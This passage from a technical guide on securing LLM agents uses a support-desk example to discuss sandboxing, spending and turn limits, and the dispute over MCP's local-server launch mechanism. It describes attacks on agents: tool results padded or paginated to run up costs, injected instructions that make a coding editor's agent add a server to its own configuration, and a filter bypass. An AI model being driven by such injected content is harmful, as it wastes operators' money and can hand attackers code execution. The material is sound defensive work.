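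*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, a July 2026 survey by Jing, Hu and colleagues, offers a way to compare this design with an ordinary sandbox. It identifies five boundaries: between the user and the agent, the agent and its tools, the agent's decisions and their execution, one agent and another, and the whole system and its environment. It classifies each failure by the boundary that broke first. For example, a malicious answer from a tool breaks the agent–tool boundary, and generated code that reads stored credentials breaks the execution boundary.

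In this scheme, IsolateGPT mainly protects the agent–tool boundary. It also gives each app its own model, which limits how one misled model can affect another. A virtual machine protects the execution boundary more strongly than IsolateGPT's processes do. The shop could need both if it installed a stranger's app that ran code.

Jing and colleagues find that research on the execution and agent–agent boundaries is less systematic than research on the user–agent and environment boundaries, which have relatively mature benchmarks. That may partly explain why IsolateGPT's figures are still useful after more than two years.

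### Permitted tools and practical costs

IsolateGPT isn't designed to stop an attack that stays inside one app. A malicious email can still take over the model that runs the email app, and that model can do whatever the app is allowed to do.

The shop's assistant has the same problem. The engineer could run it in a virtual machine that connects only to the ticket system, the customer database and the email company. If a ticket misled the assistant into emailing a customer's record to a stranger, no setting on the virtual machine would prevent it, because every connection would go to a permitted address. Restricting the recipient inside `send_email` prevents this.

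A coding agent can also do harm through its finished work. If it writes a back door into the website's code, the sandbox confines the back door only until the engineer publishes the code.

Isolation also takes time to set up and interferes with ordinary work. The coding agent will fail the first time it needs a software package from an address that isn't on the list of permitted ones, and the engineer then has to decide whether to add it. Each addition is reasonable, but after a few months the list may permit nearly everything. AISI similarly gave its agents internet access because they needed tools.

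Users lose some convenience too. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, a user gave personal details to a health app and later asked a travel app to book a flight. Without isolation, the system filled in the booking automatically and disclosed the user's heart surgery to the travel app. IsolateGPT asked for permission to share the details. When the user refused, the booking did not go through until the user typed in the missing information.

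## Unbounded planning: limits on turns, time and spending

A sandbox can cap the memory and processor time that one command uses, but the agent loop runs outside the sandbox and can start another command as soon as the last one ends. Each pass through the loop costs money, because model providers charge for the tokens a model reads and writes.

Suppose the shop adds a parcel-tracking tool, and a customer asks about a parcel the courier has lost. The tool returns "No record yet, please try again", so the model tries again and gets the same answer. Each call is harmless and passes every check on arguments and permissions. If the employee is away, the assistant may still be trying an hour later. The assistant needs an execution bound, a limit on turns, time, tool calls or spending that the model can't change.

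### How an agent fails to stop

The loop runs until the model stops calling tools, so the model determines when the work ends. According to OpenAI's *Running agents*, the Agents SDK (OpenAI's kit for building agents) also repeats the loop whenever the model hands the task to another agent. Letting the model determine when to stop is sensible because nobody knows in advance how many steps a ticket needs, but a model that keeps getting confusing results may never give a final answer.

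Retries can multiply. LangChain's *Prebuilt middleware* describes an optional component that repeats a failed tool call twice by default, then passes the error to the model. If the model calls the tracking tool five times and every attempt fails, the courier gets 15 requests. If the tool's own code also makes three attempts each time, the courier gets 45.

Several agents can also pass a task back and forth. A refunds agent might send a ticket to a deliveries agent because the parcel is late, and the deliveries agent might send it back because the customer wants a refund. Every handoff adds text to the conversation, so each one costs more than the last.

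*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop made of a few lines of ordinary code in a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. If the model returned an empty answer, the code added a request for "a real output" to the conversation and called the model again, with no limit on how often. The researchers call this an "infinite agentic loop", in which an agent can repeat costly actions, or keep adding to its history, without an effective limit. Many such loops end in practice, but only because the model happens to stop.

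NVIDIA's loop was an accident, but an attacker can provoke one through indirect prompt injection or by controlling a tool's results. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who has taken over the results of a document search the agent already uses. The search returns a padded page and a note that more matches follow on the next page. The reply fits the tool's schema, and requesting page two is a reasonable next step for the model. The paper calls this a denial-of-wallet attack because it runs up someone else's bill.

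The same missing limit can allow both the accident and the attack, but an attacker can adapt. On one model, Llama 3.3 70B, all nine of the most direct attacks ended within two turns. Attacks that began with short, ordinary-looking results lasted longer and made the model read far more.

A token limit would probably miss an expensive action repeated only a few times. Checking a tracking page 500 times wastes money on tokens, but issuing the same refund three times may cost the shop more and takes only three turns.

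### What each extra turn costs

Suppose the starting prompt contains *s* tokens and each turn adds *k* more. The model reads *s* tokens on the first turn, *s* + *k* on the second, *s* + 2*k* on the third, and so on. Over *n* turns, it reads

ns + kn(n − 1)/2

tokens in total. With a starting prompt of 2,000 tokens and 1,000 added per turn, 25 turns use 350,000 tokens:

25 × 2,000 + 1,000 × (25 × 24)/2 = 50,000 + 300,000

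A run of 100 turns uses 5.15 million tokens in total, nearly fifteen times as many as a run of 25 turns, because the model rereads every earlier result on each later turn.

Zhang and colleagues saw this in a small test where an agent made four model calls. When they padded only the first tool output with 400 tokens, each of the three later calls grew by just over 400 tokens. When they padded every output, the later calls grew by 404, 812 and 1,214 tokens.

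The formula leaves out output tokens and caching. Providers often charge less for text the model has recently processed, but each repeated token still adds to the bill. When the researchers included cache discounts, keeping the full history still cost 21% to 36% more than deleting old results or replacing them with short summaries.

In the paper's most striking result, an attack made the model read 14,293 times as many tokens as its first prompt contained, compared with a typical 24 to 55 times in harmless sessions on most of the models. The first prompt in that attack was very short, so the costs in dollars are easier to interpret. The most expensive attack cost $3.40, while the most expensive harmless session cost 2.5 cents. A shop could ignore one such attack, but a thousand tickets at that price would cost $3,400.

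### Finding loops that no limit covers

Hou and colleagues built a program that looks for these loops without running the agent. It reads the source code and translates each framework's terms into a common set of parts, such as model calls, tool calls and limits. It then builds a graph of which parts can lead to which others and looks for paths that return to their starting point.

Every agent has a repeating path, so having one isn't necessarily a fault. The program selects the repeating paths that can keep calling a model or tool, or keep adding to the history, and checks whether a limit covers each whole path. A cap of ten turns on a helper agent doesn't count if the surrounding code can restart the helper indefinitely.

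The researchers scanned 6,549 public repositories. The program found 340 candidates, a language model narrowed them to 74, and the researchers read the code and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects.

| What repeats without a limit | Failures |
|---|---|
| Retries after an error or rejected output | 17 |
| Tool calls | 16 |
| Conversations between agents | 14 |
| Steps in a workflow | 9 |
| Messages that start the agent again | 7 |
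| Other nested or delegated runs | 5 |

The 0.7% figure can't be applied to agents in general, because the scan covered only Python projects built with eight frameworks and the researchers excluded loops in which the code looks fine but the agent makes no progress. The parcel-tracking loop could be one of those. The program also missed at least seven failures that the researchers found by checking the results of other tools. When they repeated the scan, the language model discarded some real failures, leaving 64 in one run and 60 in another.

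The count could also overstate the real danger. A scan of source code can't detect a spending cap a company has set on its account with the model provider, and the study didn't measure how often the loops ran out of control in use. Other methods give very different numbers. Zhang and colleagues cite AgentDoS, which tested 20 agents with automatically generated inputs and found flaws that exhaust resources in 16 of them.

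### Limits built into frameworks

LangGraph, LangChain's library for building agents out of connected steps, limits the number of "super-steps", which are rounds in which one or more steps run, possibly in parallel. LangChain's `create_agent` function uses LangGraph but sets a much higher limit.

| Framework or component | What it limits | Default | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Super-steps in one run | 25 | Stops with an error |
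| LangChain's `create_agent` | Super-steps in one run | 9,999 | Stops with an error |
| LangChain's optional model-call limit | Model calls in a run or conversation | No limit | Ends the run |
| LangChain's optional tool-call limit | Tool calls in a run or conversation | No limit | Blocks the tool but lets the model continue |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Turns in one run | 10 | Stops with an error |

The default of 25 comes from LangChain's current documentation. The figure for OpenAI's kit comes from Tessl's *Core agents*, a third-party reference for version 0.6.0, and may have changed since. CrewAI's similar setting, `max_iter`, caps an agent's iterations. Defaults can change with any update, so developers should set the limit explicitly.

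A limit of 9,999 turns gives almost no protection. In the example above, the conversation would fill the model's context window, the most text it can read at once, long before the agent reached the limit. A window of a million tokens would be full after 999 turns, by which time the model would have read about 500 million tokens in total.

A low default is also a problem, because developers raise it when it interrupts real work. LangChain suggests a higher limit for complex graphs and uses 1,000 in its example.

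### Why a turn limit isn't enough

A turn has no fixed cost, because the model may call a dozen tools at once, write a very long answer or receive a huge file. In *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), one 512-kilobyte tool output per task raised an agent's average use from about 179,000 tokens to 913,000.

When an agent starts a helper, the helper may get a new turn count, so every agent can stay within its limit while the total keeps growing. If an agent has ten turns and starts a helper on each one, and each helper also has ten turns, the helpers can take 100 turns in total. If each helper does the same, the next level can take 1,000.

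LangChain's limit on tool calls per run resets with each message from the user, because each message starts a new run. Its limit per conversation carries over between messages, but this requires persistent storage. An attacker who opens a new ticket probably starts a new conversation, which resets that limit too.

Time limits catch some problems that other limits miss. A timeout on each tool call ends the wait when a courier's server never answers, and a deadline for the whole run stops an assistant from checking for a parcel every minute all night. But a fast agent can spend a lot before a ten-minute deadline, so a time limit isn't a good substitute for a spending limit.

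Blocking a tool doesn't necessarily stop the spending either. By default, LangChain's tool-call limit returns an error and leaves it to the model to end the run. If the model keeps calling the blocked tool, each attempt still costs money.

### A shared budget outside the model

A better design gives the whole run one budget and has ordinary code enforce it. The code can reserve the most that a model call could use before sending it, then return whatever is left over:

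```python
def call_model(request, budget):
    most = request.input_tokens + request.max_output_tokens
    if not budget.reserve(most):
        raise BudgetExhausted()
    response = provider.send(request)
    budget.settle(most, response.tokens_used)
    return response
```

Helper agents share the same `budget`, so starting one doesn't add tokens. The model can't change the budget, even if instructions in a tool output persuade it to try.

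Chen and colleagues' system divides a task into subtasks and gives each one a token allowance based on harmless runs. The allowance is never renewed, so restarting or renaming a subtask doesn't give it more tokens. The limit holds only if every model call goes through the same checkpoint and the provider enforces the maximum output length.

Zhang and colleagues check four quantities in the host application before each new model call. These are their middle settings:

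| What the host checks | Limit |
|---|---|
| Prompt size | 20,000 tokens per turn, 50,000 per session |
| Growth since the previous call | 10,000 tokens, or three times the first prompt if the growth exceeds 2,000 |
| Tool use | 5 tool-using turns in a row, 3 calls per turn, 15 calls in total |
| Spending | $0.10 |

This version checks spending after the fact, so one expensive call can overshoot the limit before the host refuses the next.

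The limits stopped all 41 recorded attacks at each of three strictness levels. Recorded attacks can't adapt to a defence, so the researchers also built seven attack sequences using knowledge of the thresholds. The most expensive one cost 10.5 cents before the host stopped it. Separate live tests gave similar results, and the growth check wrongly flagged 2 of 1,050 harmless runs.

These checks belong in the host because a tool's server doesn't have access to the total bill. An audit of 95 public MCP server and transport repositories found that only 17 had any of the four kinds of limit, and one of those limited cost. A server is a poor place to enforce most of these limits, so the low count is less serious than it sounds.

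### Checking for progress

The main argument against strict limits is that they interrupt long tasks. Zhang and colleagues ran 60 harmless workflows of 8 to 12 steps, and their middle setting interrupted every one at the sixth turn. A coding agent may need hundreds of turns, so a cap this low would make it useless.

They then changed the cap on consecutive tool-using turns to apply only when the prompt was growing suspiciously. The cap no longer interrupted any of the 60 workflows, although the spending limit still stopped seven. The system still stopped all 41 attacks, but this is weak evidence for the new rule, because the checks on growth and prompt size caught every attack first. A loop with short results, such as a repeated refund, might not trigger the cap.

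Another option is to release more money as the agent makes progress. The host has to measure that progress itself, since reports from the model or a malicious tool may be false. For the shop, it could check whether the order record now shows a replacement.

In Zhang and colleagues' test of this idea, agents with a fixed budget of 10 cents completed 13 of 24 workflows, while agents that could earn up to 16 cents completed 22. Nine of the fixed-budget runs stopped after nine of ten milestones, so a slightly larger budget might have been enough without any progress checks. The researchers acknowledge that their comparison can't separate the effect of the extra money from that of the checks.

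Chen and colleagues' system also verifies progress against trusted records and unlocks each subtask only when the previous one is complete. They tested it on τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. When not under attack, agents using Qwen3.8-Flash completed 76% of tasks and used about 180,000 tokens, both with and without the defence. The table shows the strongest version of each attack.

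| Attack | Tokens without defence | Tokens with defence | Reduction | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding in up to four tool outputs | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% | 57% to 43% |
| One very large tool output | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 76.9% | Down 3 points |
| Four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% | 43% to 48% |

A simple size limit on tool outputs may explain more of the large saving than budgets or progress checks do. These results compare the full system with an undefended agent, so they can't separate the effects of its parts. The saving against errors was small, but there was little to save, because four timeouts had barely increased the undefended agent's token use. A loop of four hundred timeouts would have been a better test.

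The first row shows that, under the heaviest padding, the defence saved tokens but also made the agent fail tasks it would have completed without the defence.

It also needs someone to define each subtask and its test for success in advance. That is possible for a replacement or a refund, but much harder for "Deal with ticket 4182" or a bug whose cause nobody knows yet.

### Limited retries and repeated actions

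A hard stop can throw away useful work. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports losing the final output and the last tool result when an agent hit its turn limit. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a LangChain user, nirgi, asks how to stop an agent early enough to keep its partial answer. Saving results as the agent works would help in both cases. Restarting wastes the first attempt and may lead to another loop.

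Chen and colleagues set aside part of the budget for recovery. All subtasks share this reserve, nothing can refill it, and the whole run has a fixed number of recovery attempts. The host restarts an interrupted subtask from results it has verified, leaving out suspicious tool outputs. Across all strengths of each attack, agents with recovery completed between 55% and 64% of tasks, compared with 21% to 31% for agents without it.

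Before retrying an action, the host has to find out whether the first attempt worked. Suppose the shop's assistant requests a refund and the payment company's reply never arrives. The refund may have failed, or it may have gone through and only the reply was lost. In Chen and colleagues' design, the host checks the records and may retry only if it can confirm that the action didn't happen.

Some tools can make repeated calls safe. The shop's code can attach an identifier to each refund, and the payment company can return the original result if it receives the same identifier again. The shop's code has to create the identifier, because a model might write a new one for each attempt and cause several refunds instead of one.

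Email is harder because many email services will send the same message twice. LangChain's retry component applies to every tool unless the developer names particular ones. If `send_email` sends a message and then times out, the component could send it twice more without a new call from the model. The shop's engineer should exclude that tool from automatic retries and allow one email per ticket unless the employee approves another.

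Attackers can also exhaust a budget deliberately to block other users. If the whole support desk shares $50 a day, someone who opens enough expensive tickets can stop the assistant for everyone by mid-morning. The engineer can limit the damage by setting a smaller allowance for each customer within the daily total, but an attacker can get around this by opening more accounts.

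## Who is responsible for which control

LangChain's programmers can write code that enforces a daily spending limit, but they can't know that the shop's limit should be $50. Many controls likewise need code from the framework's builders and settings from the business using it, so when an attack succeeds, each can reasonably blame the other. In 2026 a security company and several framework builders argued publicly over who was responsible.

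### The dispute over launching local servers

An MCP server can run on another company's computer or on the same machine as the agent. The host application starts a local server and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output, which MCP calls the stdio transport. To start the server, the application reads a command from a configuration and passes it to an official MCP SDK, which runs it.

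OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* objects that the kit will run any command. The kit returns a connection if the command starts an MCP server and an error if it doesn't, but by then the command has already run. Anyone who can change the configuration can therefore run programs with the application's permissions. If the shop's engineer builds a settings page where staff can add MCP servers by typing a command, anyone who can reach that page can take over the shop's server.

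The findings appear in OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*. OX ran commands on six live platforms and listed ten vulnerabilities in products built on the kits, nine of them rated critical. Two of the products, Bisheng and Jaaz, share a CVE number, so the list contains only nine different numbers. At publication, OX marked three of the ten as patched, six as reported and one as "warning".

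The figures in the title are less exact. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that also promotes its author's own agent gateway, MCP's Python kit had 73 million downloads, LiteLLM 57 million and FastMCP 22 million. These add up to about 150 million, but LiteLLM and FastMCP depend on the Python kit, so the total probably counts some installations twice. A downloaded kit is dangerous only if an application lets an untrusted person influence the launch command. The figure of 200,000 servers is an upper estimate, and OX found more than 7,000 that were publicly accessible.

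OX also submitted a proof-of-concept malicious server to 11 MCP registries, and nine accepted it, so a listing in most of these registries is poor evidence that anyone has checked a server. The test didn't measure how many people would have installed the malicious server.

OX asked for four changes:

- The kits would launch only servers described in a manifest, a file that declares in advance what may run.
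- The kits would restrict commands by default, to keep out high-risk programs.
- Developers would have to turn on a "dangerous mode" before launching anything with arguments that weren't fixed in advance.
- Registries would require manifests signed by developers whose identity somebody had verified.

### Which words are Anthropic's

OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* reports that Anthropic's only on-record response was the word "expected", and that the company didn't answer a request for comment.

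OX reports that Anthropic declined to change the protocol, regarded the launch mechanism as a secure default, and considered sanitising input to be the developer's job. In the reply that flyingpenguin quotes from OX's full report, Anthropic does call the behaviour "an explicit part of how stdio MCP servers work" and a secure default, but doesn't mention who should sanitise input. LangChain assigned that job to developers most plainly, telling OX that the "application author" is responsible for validating untrusted input.

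According to the same post, Anthropic later advised caution with stdio servers in its security document but did not change the code. Anthropic could have changed it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* notes that the Linux Foundation has governed MCP since December 2025, but that Anthropic still maintains the reference kits.

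### The case for changing the kits

A repair in the kits would reach every application that updates them. The main kits now get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026). Without a central repair, each product's developers have to find and fix the problem themselves. OX made more than 30 disclosures, and some went slowly. It reported the flaw in LangFlow, IBM's tool for building agents, on 11 January, and the maintainers first acknowledged it directly on 18 March.

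Many developers also can't see the risk. FastMCP and LangChain's MCP adapter pass the launch settings through unchanged, so a developer using either may never look at the function that runs the command, and the kit gives no warning. Letta AI, a platform for building agents, offered only remote connections on its settings page, but its server also accepted local ones. OX's researchers ran commands on Letta's production servers by altering a request.

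Developers who see the risk can still get the defence wrong. Flowise, another agent-building tool, permitted only certain programs and stripped special characters. OX got past both checks in one step through an option of a permitted program. A team that maintains an official kit could write and test such a check once, instead of leaving hundreds of projects to write their own.

Anthropic's own developers have made a mistake of this general kind. Guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), describes a flaw in MCP Inspector, a tool for testing servers. Before version 0.14.1, the Inspector accepted unverified input that let attackers run code on the developer's machine. Many developers who know the protocol less well will also forget to verify input.

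### The case for leaving it to applications

The launch function is meant to start programs. The kit receives the text `python parcels.py` and cannot tell whether the shop's engineer or a stranger supplied it. Python's own function for starting programs works the same way. Smimite points out that the products OX lists are all hosts or orchestrators, and argues that the flaw is their decision to pass untrusted input to a function that relies on them to check it.

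A central filter would also be hard to write. CSO Online's *RCE by design* reports that OX wants a default "allowlist" that blocks shells and programs such as `curl` and `rm`. A list of blocked programs is really a blocklist, and blocklists tend to have gaps. A true allowlist would need to include the package runners commonly used to start MCP servers, and OX used one of those to get past Flowise's filter. The Flowise case is therefore evidence against OX's remedy as well as against leaving filtering to applications.

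A software developer commenting on the Tom's Hardware article made another good objection. No check on the launch command would catch an attacker who also supplies the server, because the attacker can use an ordinary command and put the malicious code in the server.

bdtechtalks, in *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, summarises the maintainers' argument as one about flexibility. MCP is meant to work with any server in any language, so the kits avoid limiting what developers can launch.

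Applications built on the same mechanism can also differ greatly in safety. In the code editor Windsurf, an injected instruction could make the agent add a server to its own configuration, which the editor then started without asking for approval. OX considers several other editors vulnerable too, but found that Windsurf was the only one where the attack needed no action from the user. Cursor's maintainers replied that their users must first accept the configuration change. That approval step is part of the editor, and the kit couldn't have supplied it.

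Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* takes a similar view of local servers. It says that a malicious server already has code execution "by virtue of being run", and that the stdio transport "is not a sandbox". Whoever runs a server with reduced privileges has to enforce the isolation. This is sound, but it only partly answers OX, because the policy's example is a client and a server attacking each other, whereas OX's attacker is a third party who changes which program the client starts.

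### Where a change to the kits would help

OX describes four kinds of attack, and they don't all call for the same repair.

| How the attacker gets in | Example | Who can stop it most directly | What a change to the kits could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a settings page that accepts launch commands | LangFlow | The application, by requiring a login and refusing typed commands | A fixed list of servers would leave the attacker nothing useful to choose |
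| Gets past the application's own filter | Flowise | The application, by fixing the arguments as well as the program | One tested check instead of many homemade ones |
| Makes a coding agent edit its own configuration | Windsurf | The editor, by protecting the file and asking the user | Some protection, if the agent can't edit the list of servers too |
| Publishes a malicious server | The registry test | The registry, and whoever installs the server | Very little, because the server's own code can do the harm |

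OX's most modest suggestion suits the first two rows best. The developer writes out the permitted commands in advance, and the user only picks one. The shop's engineer can do this without waiting for Anthropic:

```python
SERVERS = {
    "parcels": ("python", ["parcels.py"]),
    "stock": ("python", ["stock.py"]),
}
command, args = SERVERS[choice]
```

The settings page sends only `choice`. A stranger who reaches the page can start the parcel server, which is annoying but not serious. The trick that defeated Flowise doesn't work here because the arguments are fixed along with the program. Penligent, a security vendor, similarly advises against letting anyone untrusted influence the executable, its path, the connection type or any high-risk arguments.

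The kits could require such a list and refuse everything else. That seems better than a "dangerous mode" setting, because only developers can write the list. Since the kit can't determine who wrote a command, it would have to require the setting for every launch, and developers would copy `True` from the first example they found.

It would also break existing applications, including the many that never let anyone else change their configuration. A long notice period would reduce the disruption, and the protocol already has a 12-month deprecation policy. The question is also still open, as the remit of the Model Context Protocol project's Security Interest Group includes isolation for local servers and ways for clients to verify the programs they start.

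Anthropic was right that launching programs is intended behaviour, but the kits could still make the dangerous use harder to trigger by accident, as OX argued. OX sells a product that detects the pattern, so it has a commercial interest, but its case for better defaults doesn't depend on its estimate of 200,000 servers.

### What framework builders count as their own flaws

Under the Model Context Protocol policy, the maintainers accept responsibility for problems that arise from the specification or the official kits, including injection bugs, authentication bypasses, leaked tokens, sandbox escapes and one customer's access to another's data. The policy also asks whoever receives a report about one kit to check the others for the same problem, so that the fixes can be released together. The maintainers say that many MCP flaws come from patterns the kits share, which supports OX's point about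 central repairs.

It excludes reports of bugs that only let a local client or server crash the other or use up its resources, unless an attacker can reach the same code through a remote connection.

In its reply to OX, LangChain divided responsibility more simply, making application authors responsible for untrusted input. Taken literally, that would cover nearly everything an agent handles, including the model's own output after it has read a stranger's ticket. FastMCP has the same launch behaviour, and its maintainers also declined to call it a vulnerability, but they attributed it to the MCP specification. Google called the behaviour in Gemini CLI, its command-line agent, a known issue and planned no fix in the near term.

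Microsoft, by contrast, took responsibility for both flaws in Semantic Kernel and fixed them in the framework. The fixes removed little useful functionality, because agents needed neither the exposed file-transfer helper nor a search filter that ran model output as code. MCP's SDKs, however, must be able to start programs in order to support local servers.

Spring's search-filter flaw is a closer comparison. It affected only applications that passed user-supplied input as a filter, so by LangChain's rule those applications should have validated the input. Spring nevertheless published it as a flaw in Spring. That was right, because developers expect a framework to treat a search value as data, even though they expect it to run a launch command.

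That suggests a workable rule in which a framework builder should be responsible for code that turns data into a command, and for dangerous abilities that a developer didn't request or couldn't reasonably notice. An application developer should be responsible for who can use the abilities the application requests. By this rule, LangFlow made a mistake with its open settings page, and Anthropic made a smaller one by leaving the warning out of the kits.

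### A division of the work

The table applies the same reasoning to the rest of a tool call.

| Control | Who can enforce it | Who knows the right setting | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which tools the model sees | Framework | Application developer | Offer only the functions the developer has named |
| Catching changed tool definitions | Framework or MCP client | Application developer | Withhold a changed tool until somebody approves it |
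| Launching local servers | MCP kit and host application | Application developer | Refuse any command the application hasn't listed in full |
| Checking arguments | Framework for the schema, the tool's code for the rest | Tool author and application developer | Reject calls that don't match the schema, and keep model output away from shells |
| Screening tool outputs | Framework, with the model developer's training | Application developer | Treat every output as untrusted |
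| Tracking where data came from | Framework | Application developer | Treat unlabelled data as untrusted |
| Limiting permissions | The service that holds the data | Application developer and the data's owner | Grant nothing automatically, and make credentials expire |
| Asking for approval | Framework | Application developer | Ask before actions that are hard to reverse, and approve only the exact call |
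| Isolating commands | Operating system, or the company that hosts the agent | Application developer | One folder and no network |
| Limiting turns and spending | Framework and model provider | Application developer | A low limit that includes helper agents |
| Logging tool calls | Framework | Whoever runs the agent | Record every call somewhere the agent can't edit |

The application developer appears in almost every row of the third column, so replies like LangChain's sound reasonable, but a developer who knows the right setting may not be able to build the control. For example, the shop's engineer knows that a ticket should never cost more than a dollar, but can't be expected to implement a budget that several helper agents share.

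The last column matters most when the developer sets nothing. A framework builder can choose a default that refuses, asks or stops without knowing anything about the shop. If that default is too strict, legitimate work fails and the shop soon notices, as with an allowlist. The shop may not notice a permissive default, such as LangChain's step limit, until something goes wrong.

Strict defaults fail when developers turn them off. If developers spend their first hour with a new framework getting errors, they will search for the setting that disables the checks, and tutorials will soon include it. Defaults therefore need to be easy to satisfy properly. Naming three tools takes a minute, but labelling the source of every field in a customer database takes much longer, and most people would probably switch off a framework's data tracking if it required this of everyone. For data tracking, it may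 be wiser to apply the strict default only once a developer has chosen to use the feature.

Logging is in the table because it makes the other controls easier to correct. The NSA recommends recording every tool call with its exact parameters and the identities involved, and a hash of the result where possible. The hash lets an investigator confirm later what a tool returned without the log storing another copy of a customer's record. The parameters can still contain private data, so the shop has to decide who may read the log and how long to keep it.

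The table assumes that different companies build the framework and the application, but many products are both. LangFlow is an application built with MCP's kits and a framework for people who build agents. If LangFlow passed all responsibility for launch commands to its users, as the kits had passed it to LangFlow, it would fall to someone who has never heard of the stdio transport. A company whose product is both has to check what it passes to the kit and choose safe settings for the people who build on its product.

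For the shop, the engineer supplies a few pages of settings: the three tools, the full commands for any local servers, the people who may receive email, the actions that need approval and the spending limit per ticket. LangChain can't supply these settings, but it can supply the code that enforces most of them.

### Whether the July 2026 revision moved duties to developers

Kale, who has built agent systems on MCP for two years, argues that the July revision "shifts enforcement from the protocol to your endpoints and developers". If so, the table is already out of date.

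His argument rests mostly on the removal of sessions. A server that used to check a user once, when a session began, now has to check every request or have a gateway do it. Developers also have to validate the handles that replaced session data, and tie each long-running task to a user's identity.

Developers do need to do these things, but most of them already needed to before July. Two months before the revision, the NSA pointed out that MCP did not define how to connect a session to an identity and left this to implementers. A server that checked users only at the start of a session was relying on its own code, and the protocol had never guaranteed that this was enough. The revision removes a convenient place for the check, so teams that upgrade without moving it elsewhere will lose it.

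The revision also moved some duties towards the framework builders. Its stricter rules on which authorisation server a client is dealing with are the same for every application, so the official kits can implement them once. According to Kale, all four main kits supported the new version by the end of its first day. A kit could also issue handles already tied to an authenticated user, so the shop would only have to decide what each user may do.

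Kale's example of MCP Apps adds a responsibility more than it transfers one. The feature lets a server send a small web page that the host displays inside the conversation. If an attacker stores a malicious script through one of the server's tools, the script can run when somebody opens that page. The host limits the damage by confining the script to an isolated frame, which the host's builder is responsible for keeping secure. The shop's engineer only has to decide which servers may show pages.

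The claim is therefore about half right. Developers who write MCP servers have to add more checks themselves, but the things only an application developer can know are still the same.

### What official guidance assigns

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026) groups its advice by intended reader. CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, announced it on 1 May 2026 as joint guidance with the NSA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

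| Stage | Main readers | Examples of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Developers | Give each agent its own identity, and build in points where a person can interrupt it |
| Development | Developers and vendors | Restrict agents to approved tools and versions, and verify outside components |
| Deployment | Vendors and operators | Make agents stop and ask when uncertain, and isolate high-risk ones |
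| Operation | Vendors and operators | Grant the fewest privileges, check authorisation for each request and limit resource use |

This is clearer than most security advice, but the agencies use "developers" for everyone who builds an agentic system, without separating the people who write LangChain from the engineer who uses it. Neither side of the OX dispute can therefore claim their support. The shop's engineer is both a developer and an operator, so all four rows apply.

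The agencies say that designers or operators should decide when an action needs human approval, and should never leave that decision to the agent. They also want tool descriptions to follow a standard format and avoid persuasive language. An organization can't impose this on outside tool developers, but a registry or framework could.

One scenario in the guidance closely resembles the shop's. An organisation with an agent that sorts support tickets gives an outside scheduling component broad access at start-up without reviewing it. When an attacker takes over the component, the agent keeps relying on the permission check it made at start-up, and the attacker reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies attribute this to the organisation's design and configuration. A framework that repeated the permission check for each request would have made this mistake harder to make,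 but the organisation would still have had to write the policy.

The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Applied strictly, this advice rules out the shop's assistant, because it reads private customer records.

The NSA's guidance on MCP, released on 20 May (NSA, 2026), is more critical of the protocol. The agency compares MCP to early web protocols, calls its design "flexible and underspecified", and lists what the protocol leaves to implementers: user roles, token expiry, audit logs, and fresh consent when a trusted server changes. It wants secure defaults to come from both careful implementation and clearer specifications.

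Nearly all of the NSA's recommendations nevertheless address the people who adopt MCP or write clients and servers, presumably because they can act now. The NSA advises them to prefer maintained servers, validate parameters in context, sandbox each tool, and scan their networks for unauthorised MCP servers. It also recommends running servers locally when they handle private data, so that the data doesn't leave the organisation. Given OX's findings, those local servers also need restricting, because they otherwise run with the application's permissions.

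Security teams also use the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*, a list from a nonprofit that publishes widely used rankings of software risks. The joint guidance lists it as a further resource. It is organised by type of risk, such as tool misuse and supply-chain weaknesses, so it is more useful to an engineer checking for gaps than to two companies deciding who should fix them. None of these documents is legally binding.

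### What EU law assigns

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, is legally binding. It assigns duties based on who supplies a product commercially rather than who can best repair a flaw.

Most of the duties fall on the manufacturer, the company that puts a digital product on the EU market under its own name. The manufacturer must supply the product with a secure default configuration and deal with vulnerabilities throughout a support period. Under the 2024 text, manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities from 11 September 2026, and most other obligations begin on 11 December 2027.

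These duties don't apply to people who publish open-source software without supplying it commercially. An organisation that gives lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use can count as a "steward". Stewards must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but they don't face the Act's fines. A foundation that maintains a protocol might count as a steward. It is less clear how the Act treats a free software kit from a company that sells AI models, since the kit helps sell the models.

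A manufacturer that builds an open-source component into its product must take due care in choosing and integrating it. If it finds a vulnerability in the component, it must tell the maintainer and deal with the problem in its own product. A company that sells an agent built on LangChain or MCP's kits therefore can't satisfy a regulator by pointing out that the flaw was in open-source code someone else wrote. In practice, much of the legal burden falls on the company that ships the application, which is also where LangChain's reply put the technical burden. This gives the company a reason to choose frameworks with safe defaults.

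The shop built its assistant for its own staff and doesn't sell it, so the Act doesn't treat the shop as a manufacturer. Data-protection law still makes the shop responsible for its customers' records.
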